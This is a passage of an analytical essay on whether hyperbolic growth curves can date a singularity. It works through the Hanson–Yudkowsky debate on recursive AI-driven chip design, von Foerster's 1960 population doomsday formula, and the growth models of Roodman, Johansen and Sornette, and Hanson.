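| 1 | 0.50 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.16 | 0.58 | 2, 1.16, 0.67, 0.39 | 4.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no limit |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | no limit |

Yudkowsky's scenario has f equal to 1. When f is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so growth is exponential. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last even though the researchers keep getting faster, as in the case Hanson described. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to say that the recursion could outpace the difficulty of any task. In Sandberg's general rule, where X grows at the rate gX^φ, the exponent φ is 2 − log₂ f, which equals 1 when f is 2.

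However, Yudkowsky could have made a weaker assumption. Even if each doubling were 50 or 90 per cent harder than the last, speed would still become infinite at a definite date. But the date is very sensitive to f, the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to the last one's, when f is close to 2. A forecaster who puts f between 1.5 and 1.9 gets a wait of anywhere from 8 to 40 years, and one who can't exclude 2 can't set a latest date.

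In the same thread, Eugene Leitl (1996) rejected the premise that computer power was still doubling every two years. He thought that computers were already in "the saturation zone" and that the rate at which memory could supply data was hardly rising. He expected one jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a limit on how finely manufacturers could print circuits with light, and then a wait for nanotechnology. He was right about parallel machines but too pessimistic about computing power per dollar. Still, his objection applies to machine designers as much as to human ones. When a type of chip reaches a physical limit, no amount of research will double its speed again, and the doublings stop until somebody finds another type.

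### What did more researchers do for Moore's law?

Hanson returned to the argument in the September 1998 debate with *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998). He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and pointed to two problems. Economic growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, even though human brains got no faster. And in the past century, processors had become enormously faster, but growth had sped up little.

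Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter. He expected their total power to overtake that of human brains within a few decades. If computers could use that power as well as people do, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow with it. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its present rate, this would mean a doubling about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Faster growth would require the doubling time to shrink.

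Yudkowsky's essay gave a reason for the hardware doubling time to shrink. On 18 September, in another of the posts in Finney and colleagues, Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If it was everyone's, the argument did not fit the past. The population had grown for ages while computer hardware did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. If only hardware researchers' thinking counted, doubling times should have shortened in proportion to their numbers. He believed they had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that a crowd of them could have achieved much in 1700.

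Doubling times had shortened somewhat. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives a doubling time of two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year by the late 1990s. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that, over long enough spans, the main measures of performance all appear to improve faster than exponentially. But Hanson's objection was about proportion, since each researcher contributes less to each doubling if the doubling time falls by half while the number of researchers grows many times over.

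The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later supplied the sort of figures Hanson had asked for. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they estimated that doubling the density of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That increase took about forty years, or twenty doublings at one every two years. If the increase was steady and the number of researchers is a fair measure of research, f is the twentieth root of 18, or about 1.16.

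An f of 1.16 is well below 2. Hanson's evidence, a steady doubling time with a growing research staff, does show that each doubling is harder than the last. But if f had been 2, chipmakers would have had to double their staff with every doubling of density to keep the same pace, a millionfold increase over the whole period instead of an 18-fold one. Human researchers didn't think any faster as chips improved, so the extra staff only offset the extra difficulty. If the researchers' own speed had doubled each time, as Yudkowsky supposed, the same f would have brought infinite speed in 4.8 years.

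Hanson's doubt about hiring twice as many people does not weaken this result much either. Extra people get in each other's way and duplicate work, while one person who thinks twice as fast does not. Suppose 18 times as many researchers do only 4.2 times as much useful research (the square root of 18). Then the research needed for each doubling has risen more slowly than the number of researchers suggests, and f is only about 1.07. Faster minds would gain more than the history of hiring implies, though adding more machines would cause the same duplication as adding more people.

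On the same day in 1998, Damien Sullivan challenged a different point, Yudkowsky's description of the existing researchers as "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used programs to lay out and simulate chips before building them, so each generation of chips helped to design the next. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have produced the latest chips in two years without the previous ones. He also thought it misleading to compare the world's computing power with all human thought, since most thought goes into seeing, talking and "surviving office politics", and very little into designing chips. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but saw no reason why growth would become explosive instead of staying exponential.

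If computers already do part of the research, the 18-fold figure understates how much research has grown. Suppose that people and computers contribute equally, so that the amount of research is the square root of the product of staff and computing power. With each doubling, staff grew by a factor of 1.16 and computing power by a factor of 2, so research grew by √(1.16 × 2), or about 1.52. Raising f to 1.52 increases the time to infinite speed from 4.8 years to 8.4. The larger the computers' existing share, the later the date, but there is still a fixed date unless computers already do all of the research.

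Yudkowsky later guessed that this share was tiny. He and Hanson resumed their argument in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. In one post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers used computers from 1998 or from 2018. He thought a doubling time of 18 months might become 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. Ten years of progress at the old rate makes a computer about 100 times as fast, so by this guess a hundredfold improvement in the engineers' tools makes them only about 6 per cent more productive.

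He admitted that he did not work at Intel, and the numbers are not measurements. But he and Sullivan could both be right, because engineers may need computers and still gain little from faster ones. If so, we can learn little from past experience with design software about what happens when the designers themselves run on the chips.

### What did Yudkowsky himself expect?

In his reply to Hanson on 18 September, Yudkowsky conceded that the passage was an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, not a technical argument for them. He did not find recursive Moore's law plausible as a scenario, because nothing justified assuming an endless series of doublings or AIs with exactly the abilities of human researchers. He called it a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He meant it to show that once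 machines can influence the speed of progress, the curve of human progress no longer applies.

The argument does show that, but it is not a minimal case. A minimal case should use only premises that a sceptic would accept, and Hanson had rejected the premise that difficulty stays constant two years earlier.

Yudkowsky then gave a forecast that did not depend on the series. With computing power equal to a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could create a mind with superhuman scientific ability within five years. With less computing power, he would probably need ten. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". He offered no calculation for this interval, and his reason for expecting a Singularity was his own confidence that he could do the work. In 2001 he expected the last stage to take a couple of weeks, because an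 AI could improve its software and acquire more hardware without waiting for better chips. He later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

Yudkowsky reasoned more carefully in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), which he wrote in response to the other comments in the debate. It describes a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite its own code, in terms of three quantities. Power is the computing available to the program, efficiency is how well its code uses that power, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. Power stays fixed for months at a time, until better hardware arrives.

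Whether this loop keeps going depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the program ends up about 21 per cent more intelligent and stops there, however fast it works. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the improvement continues. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck at first, because it could make small improvements to its code but would not yet understand its overall design. He thought its intelligence would rise sharply past the human level once it understood that design.

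Max More had argued that reaching human-level AI would not lead quickly to anything much smarter. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He admitted that a program might stay at the human level while its computing power doubled two or three times, and guessed that this could last ten years at most. He also left open whether the improvement would continue forever, become infinite in finite time (a finite-time singularity), or die out at a level far above human intelligence.

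Hanson had wanted the debate to test Vinge's view, and he thought Yudkowsky's was no substitute. Yudkowsky (1998) had argued in a post of 11 September, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, that Vinge's idea was too abstract to test without a specific AI design, and that people arguing by analogy could never settle anything. Hanson (1998) answered that Yudkowsky's assumptions were unusual and his analysis so opaque that people would spend their time trying to understand it. Both had a point. *Singularity Analysis* addresses the right question about gains, but it contains no measurement that would answer it.

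Chess offers some evidence for Hanson's remark that computer power is not smartness. Princeton CITP published a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength in which a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If each doubling of speed adds the same number of points, a program on a computer that follows Yudkowsky's hyperbola will have gained only thirty times that number by the thirtieth doubling, about a tenth of a second before the curve becomes infinite.

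But the straight line depends on the scale. A 100-point lead gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. So when the rating rises steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially. The graph shows that a measure of skill can grow much more slowly than the computing behind it, but it doesn't show which scale would be appropriate for skill at designing computers.

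### Work that fast thinkers cannot hurry

The formula with f includes only thinking. A new chip speeds up the researchers only after a factory has made it and someone has tested and installed it. More had pointed out in the 1998 debate that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Suppose that doubling machine speed takes two years at first, with 18 months spent on thinking and six months on building and testing. Faster machines shorten only the thinking. Even if no doubling is harder than the last, the doubling time cannot fall below six months, so growth approaches an exponential in which speed quadruples every year. With any fixed delay, however short, speed never becomes infinite on a particular date.

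The result changes again if building and testing also get harder. The last column of the table shows the case where each doubling needs 16 per cent more thinking and 16 per cent more building and testing than the one before, and only the thinking speeds up.

| Doubling | Everything speeds up, f = 1 | Six months fixed, f = 1 | Thinking and testing both get 16 per cent harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 years | 2.00 years | 2.00 years |
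| 2nd | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| 5th | 0.13 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| 8th | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.45 |
| 11th | 0.002 | 0.50 | 2.21 |
| First ten together | 4.0 | 8.0 | 14.2 |

In the last case, progress speeds up for about six years and then slows down. By the eleventh doubling, progress is slower than when people did all the work, because building and testing take up nearly all the time. The machines still make ten doublings in 14 years instead of 20, but this is closer to More's Surge than to Yudkowsky's infinity. This case differs from the earlier formula with an f of 1.16 only in that a quarter of the original work no longer speeds up.

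The machines might find ways to shorten this part of the work. Finney had suggested that computers would run larger and more realistic simulations than a human mind can, and good simulations could replace some experiments. Yudkowsky relied on molecular nanotechnology to make building nearly as fast as thinking, though he said he had only a "good amateur's grasp" of it and took the speed on Drexler's authority. He said that if Drexler worried about programming such fast computers, he would assure him that the programming seemed more likely to succeed than nanotechnology. He knew of nobody who understood all the fields well enough to work out the whole curve. The forecast of an hour to a year therefore depended on experts in different fields trusting each other's optimism.

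Money also limits the pace. Growing chip sales paid for the 18-fold growth in research staff. Even if a machine could design a new chip in a week, someone would still have to pay for the factory, and the owners of the previous factory may want to recover its cost before they replace it. If investors need two years of sales before they fund the next generation, the doubling time will stay near two years however fast the design work is.

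### Can better algorithms close the loop?

Machines could avoid some of these delays by improving algorithms instead of chips. If an algorithm gets the same result with half the computing, the existing hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast, without a new factory.

John Crox reported in 2025 that the efficiency of algorithms tripled each year, which allows a rough estimate of f for this kind of research. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every 7.6 months. As with chips, f is the growth in research over one doubling if the pace is steady. It is below 2 if research grew more slowly than efficiency.

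The answer depends on what counts as research. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every year, and so grew by a factor of about 1.55 in the time efficiency took to double. If AIs took over all the work and only the number of researchers mattered, each doubling of efficiency would take 77 per cent as long as the last, and the endless series of doublings would take about 2.8 years in total.

But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Effective computing power had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of three, so the computing itself had grown by a factor of about three and a half. If experiments grew at that rate and determined the pace of research, f is about 2.2. Then, even if better algorithms doubled the number of useful experiments each time, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would take about 12 per cent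 longer for each doubling than for the last. If they did not, it would slow down faster.

These calculations are rough, because the growth in staff is only an assumption and the computing used to train large models may be a poor guide to the computing used for experiments. Still, reasonable inputs give values of f both above and below 2, so the record of 2020 to 2025 does not settle whether automated research would speed up or slow down. To find out, someone would have to measure how much faster algorithms improve when a laboratory adds only staff, and when it adds only computers. Hanson asked Moravec for much the same measurement in 1998.

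## Can the growth of population and output be extended to a date?

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, found that each doubling of the world's population seemed to take about half as long as the last, the same pattern as in Yudkowsky's imaginary computers. They published the result in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". By their formula, the population would become infinite on that day.

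### The doomsday formula

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola C/(T − t). The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve.

The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The economist David Roodman, who returned to the problem sixty years later, suspects that the three chose the day informally and then fitted the rest of the formula to it (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

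Biologists usually expect a population's growth to slow as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. In their view, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the population. With the exponent they found, doubling the population roughly doubles the growth rate.

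They also claimed that the formula would have worked in the past. Using the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Each of these errors is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then left until 2026, and anyone whose error is a fixed share of the remaining time will seem more accurate every century. The errors are also measured against the formula's own date, not against an actual event. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as they pointed out themselves.

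### How long did population follow the curve?

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years when the population passed each billion. The table compares these and some later figures with the formula.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate by the formula, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
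| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

The population stayed above the curve for about thirty years. In an abstract called *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that it was still above the curve in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the population fell below the curve in about 1993.

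But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's long before that. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year, while the formula required 1.7. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula required 2.1. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account of his work, says the growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, though other sources put the peak as early as 1963 or as late as 1970. The population stayed above the curve for another two decades only because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s. A population count in 1990 would therefore have matched the formula closely, although the acceleration that produced its date had ended about twenty years earlier.

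The day passed quietly. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published on 13 November, compared the formula's figure of more than 25 billion for 2020 with the United Nations' estimate of 8.2 billion for 2024. This understates the formula's error, because the formula gives 63 billion for 2024. The economist Javier Birchenall told ABC News that the paper was a provocative warning and not a literal prophecy. According to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern thinks it was a kind of conjuring trick by von Foerster, an amateur stage magician, who gave rigorous science an absurd title to draw attention to a serious matter. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* took the paper at face value in 1960, describing his "earnest and scholarly equations".

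The prediction applied only if the population went on growing as it had for two thousand years, and the three hoped it would not. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", some means of cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, although no one built a peoplo-stat.

### From people to ideas to more people

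This curve later gained an economic explanation, which a good fit alone does not provide. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a feedback loop much like the one in the extropians' FAQ, in which new technology supports more people and a larger population finds the next technology sooner. Johansen and Sornette set out a simple version with three assumptions.

Kremer assumed that people multiply until output per person falls back to subsistence. If L is the population and Y is total output, Y/L therefore stays constant. He also assumed that output depends on technology A and on the number of workers, with diminishing returns because land is limited:

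Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1.

Finally, every person has some chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone else can copy it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people, which gives dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant. Putting the three together gives

dL/dt = ((1 − α)/α) · B · L².

This is Sandberg's general rule with an exponent of 2, so the population becomes infinite on a definite date. Suppose α is one half, so that the population the land can feed rises in step with technology. If four million people improve their technology by 0.01 per cent a year, the population also grows by 0.01 per cent a year. Once there are eight million people, both grow by 0.02 per cent a year.

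Kremer tested this with estimates of population going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population. Roodman reports a version in which the growth rate was proportional to the population raised to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11 in the exponent, for data up to 1960. The oldest figures are very uncertain. Kremer took them from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, and Hanson later dismissed them as "forty year old speculations".

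Comparing isolated regions is another way to test whether more people produce more ideas. For thousands of years, four regions (Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania) had almost no contact with one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest in the region with the most people, and it did. Although four regions are a small sample and also differed in climate, crops and animals, this comparison tests the effect of population on technology directly, which fitting a curve to the world total cannot do.

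### What broke the loop?

The assumption that more output leads to more people failed. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children each in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20, although output per person had risen enormously. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) gives the usual explanation. The population had grown because medicine, sanitation and better food kept more children alive. Once fewer children died, parents had fewer, especially as they moved to cities and could get contraceptives. Roodman prefers the economist Oded Galor's account, in which new technology made skills more valuable, so parents chose to raise fewer children and educate them for longer.

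The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. Two thousand years of population totals would not have helped anyone in 1960 foresee that people would have fewer children as the world got richer, because the totals contained no earlier example of this happening worldwide. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026).

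Rising output may still speed up growth, because a richer world can pay for more research even if it has no more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity in von Foerster's equation, but that artificial intelligence might revive it by turning money into researchers. This is a reason to follow output as well as population, as later forecasters did.

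### Later dates from longer records

Johansen and Sornette, both physicists, fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, world output and stock-market indices. Their simplest fit to population gave 2078. They then added waves that get shorter as the final date approaches, which brought the curve about four times closer to the data, and found two solutions, 2056 and 2079. To test how stable the date was, they repeated the fit with a few points removed from either end of the series, or with one added. Seven of the eight versions gave dates within ten years of 2052, and the exception was the series that stopped in 1970.

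They thought it remarkable that population, output and share prices all pointed to about the same time. Population and output agreed partly because the early output figures were largely derived from population. The output figures came from the economist Brad De Long, who, as Roodman explains, had no direct measurements of income before 1820 and estimated it from the rate of population growth.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They compared the world to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. Real systems never reach infinity, so they took the 1970 peak in population growth as a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. The peak came about 80 years before their date for the singularity, a gap of only 4 per cent of the period they had studied.

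This way of counting makes the gap look small. Without the waves, their curve has the population growing by about 1.6 per cent a year in 1970, 3 per cent in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2020. Growth never got much above 2 per cent, so the rounding-off removed the acceleration that would have made the approach to 2052 unusual. Counting this way also protects the theory from failure, because slower growth is taken to confirm that the transition has begun, while faster growth would have confirmed the curve. Their extrapolation of the Dow Jones index of American shares was easier to check. They expected it to reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and it ended 2020 at about 30,600, though they had advised taking the later part of this curve with a "hand-full of salt".

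### Roodman's model

Roodman did his study for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Cotra's biological anchors. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it reflected the capacity to innovate better than population did. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

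Roodman explains the acceleration with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. After one more generation, output reaches 1,764. Standard economic models avoid this because they treat the growth of technology and labour as set outside the model. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth became almost impossible, and the economy either exploded or decayed.

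His statistical model has a single quantity, world product Y, and at each moment

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where s, B and δ are constants. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average, and if B is above zero, it accelerates. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long.

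Roodman had hoped that the random shocks in his model would make infinite output merely possible. Instead, starting from 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. It put the chance that output would never become infinite at about one in 10⁶⁹. That figure is not believable for the world economy because, as Roodman notes, it measures the uncertainty within the model, and it leaves out the chance that the model has the wrong form.

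The table shows how much the date depends on the data and the curve.

| Source | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population, to 1958 | 2026 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, to 1998, simple curve | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, curve with waves, seven versions | 2052 ± 10 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Dow Jones index, from 1790, without and with waves | 2068, 2053 |
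| Roodman | World product from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 ± 9 |
| Roodman | The same, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Roodman | World product from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 ± 8 |
| Roodman | Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman | De Long's output figures, to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman | Population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 ± 48 |

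Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date. When Roodman multiplied or divided the oldest figures by nearly three, and changed later ones by less, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The last few decades of data matter much more. The same model gives 2047 when fitted to the series through 2019, but 2031 when the series stops in 2000.

World product doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last, the next will take 13 years and the one after that 9, and output will become infinite in about 2060. That is later than Roodman's median because growth has been slower than his model predicts. If the next doubling also takes 19 years, the same calculation will then give a date of about 2079, so under steady growth the predicted date stays about forty years away.

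Roodman calls the prediction that output will become infinite in 2047 "impossible" and says it conflicts with the laws of physics. New inventions take time to spread, which is enough to rule out a true infinity, though output could still become enormous. In another simulation, he added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. Output shot up and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than its recent past suggests, and that if the long-run pattern continues there will be some sort of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he does not say when.

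### Is output still accelerating?

Roodman's model fits the whole record much better than a model with exponential growth does, so the acceleration is real. But when he fitted his model only to the data before each date and compared its forecast with what followed, the errors formed a pattern. They would be scattered at random if the model were right. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated histories, and in 1870 and 1913 it was higher than in more than 90 per cent of them. Every figure since 1990 has been low compared with the simulations. The versions with yearly data after 1950 also fail the formal tests, and Roodman suspects that the preferred version passes one of them only because it has fewer data points.

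The model does far worse with income per person. When it is fitted to that series and started in the Stone Age, income per person reaches infinity by 6600 BCE in the typical simulation.

Economists disagree about how to explain the recent steady growth. Roodman finds it harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and he knows of no simple theory that predicts this without assuming it. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the steadiness is not a mystery. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires a steadily growing population, and growth accelerates only if extra output produces extra people. After about 1880, extra output no longer produced extra people in the leading economies, and growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021),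 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses the change in fertility to explain both the long acceleration and the last 150 years of steady growth.

Roodman replies that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and income growth did not fall with it. Income growth may have held up because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, as it did during the 18-fold rise in chip research. But this can't continue forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. If the fertility explanation is right, the next change should be a slowdown, unless something other than people starts doing the research. I find that explanation the more convincing of the two because it specifies which link broke and when.

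*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) goes further and questions whether growth is even exponential. It examines total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If growth is additive, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. A rise from 100 to 101 is 1 per cent, but the same rise from 200 is only half a per cent. Across countries and periods, the data favoured additive growth, even when the economists began by assuming it was unlikely. Professional forecasts also fitted additive growth better.

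This is strong evidence against a hyperbola in modern productivity. A straight line can't describe the whole of history, however, because it reaches zero if extended far enough back. The slope must have increased at some point from a much lower value in earlier centuries.

### Hanson's eras

Hanson thought growth had changed in a few jumps, with long steady periods between them. In June 1998 he announced the idea to the Extropians list in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. He wrote that the world economy was doubling every 15 years and, if history is a guide, might change within about 50 years to a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

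In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson found that three eras of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) fit a two-million-year series for world product well. Each era multiplied output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If a new era followed the same pattern, output would double about every 55 days. Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such an era might begin within the next century.

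To get an earlier or more exact date, a forecaster has to decide when the industrial era began and how much growth it has left. By Roodman's figures, output was $741 billion in 1820 and about 99 times that in 2019. If the era began in 1820 and ends when output has grown 200-fold, it has about one doubling left after 2019, which at 15 years a doubling puts the end in about 2034. If it ends at 500-fold, the date is about 2054, so "a few hundred" is too loose to narrow the date down. In his post to the list, Hanson described the current era as only about a century old, which would make both dates later.

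The pattern also rests on only two transitions between three eras, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two examples cannot show how much the next jump might differ from the last, or whether there will be one. Even the number of eras is uncertain, since a sum of four exponentials fitted the series as well as a combination of three. According to Johansen and Sornette, when Hanson plotted the same data against a hyperbola ending in 2050, the points lay near a straight line with some waves in it. *A note on historical economic growth* likewise allows that the speed of the industrial era could come from either continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth.

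Over the very long run, the two readings have much the same implications. If every era lasts eight doublings and each is a hundred times faster than the last, the era after industry lasts about 14 months, the next about four days, and infinitely many eras fit into less than 15 months. Hanson avoided this result because he predicted only one new era. For the present, though, a hyperbola implies that growth should be speeding up, while Hanson's version implies that it should stay steady until the next jump. The high figures of 1820 to 1913 and the low ones since 1990 fit Hanson's version better.

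That success makes the date harder to find, because if growth is steady until an era ends, forecasters can't use it to tell how soon the end will come. They would need to know what causes the jump. Hanson proposed a cause in another June 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*. At present, he argued, investors compete until returns fall to the lowest rate that will persuade people to save instead of spend, so human impatience limits growth. If some technology could absorb vast amounts of investment and still pay high returns, people would invest nearly everything they had, and only the world's wealth would limit growth. Judging from historical trends, he expected this change in about 150 years, or around 2150. In the same month, he had told the list that it might come within about 50 years.

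## Why can a curve fit the past and still give no date?

In June 1998 Hanson derived two dates about a century apart from much the same history of growth. Anyone who extends a curve has to choose what to measure, which data to include and which formula to fit, and past data seldom show which choices are right. Members of the circle said so at the time. Ray Kurzweil, who later made the best-known forecasts of this kind, had a reply to most of the objections.

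### Which quantity should a forecaster follow?

In his comment for the 1998 debate, Alexander Chislenko wrote that his favourite measures of progress had changed several times in 25 years, as had other people's. People first watched population, which for a while followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy use, and when that slowed, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the hottest trend at the time. All of history then seems to have been preparing for that one quantity to explode, and people forget that they recently felt the same about another.

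A logistic curve makes its largest yearly gain at half its ceiling, and every gain after that is smaller. Someone who picks the quantity with the most impressive recent gains will therefore often pick one near the middle of its S-curve, just before it slows. For example, von Foerster and his students published their population formula in 1960, and the population growth rate peaked within about ten years.

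Chislenko also said that projecting a trend without studying its causes gives no law, "just a mental exercise". He and his son had once calculated how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A child is about 50 centimetres long at birth and about a metre tall at four or five, so the trend is real up to that age. If it continued, he would reach five metres before he was 17. People reject this forecast because they know how other children have grown, not because the boy's own measurements rule it out.

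Computing power per dollar is the best counterexample to Chislenko, because it was not about to peak in 1998. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, preferred it to the number of transistors on a chip because it reflects every kind of improvement, including better designs for the rest of the machine. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. A trend that has lasted a century and continued through several technologies is safer to extrapolate than twenty years of growth in a single technology.

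Chislenko's second worry applies even to a quantity that keeps growing. More computing solves some problems completely once it passes a threshold, but he thought progress on others, such as weather forecasting, had already stopped. He wrote that if people could model a small insect's intelligence now, a million times the memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects" unless somebody also found better designs.

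A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences, as an economic example in the Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re* shows. In 1966, *Time* magazine extrapolated productivity growth and expected people to receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in the dollars of the day. Productivity did keep rising exponentially, but the stipend never came. Possible reasons include growing inequality, public rejection of nuclear power, and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit.

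### Which events should a forecaster count?

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single quantity by counting important events of every kind. Krieger and colleagues suggest scoring each discovery or event in history for importance and keeping those above some cut-off. The remaining events become more frequent towards the present. The best fit, they write, is a hyperbola like 1/(T − x), where x is the year and T lies in the near future. But they warn that this pattern could be "observational selection bias", a result of how people learn about and choose events.

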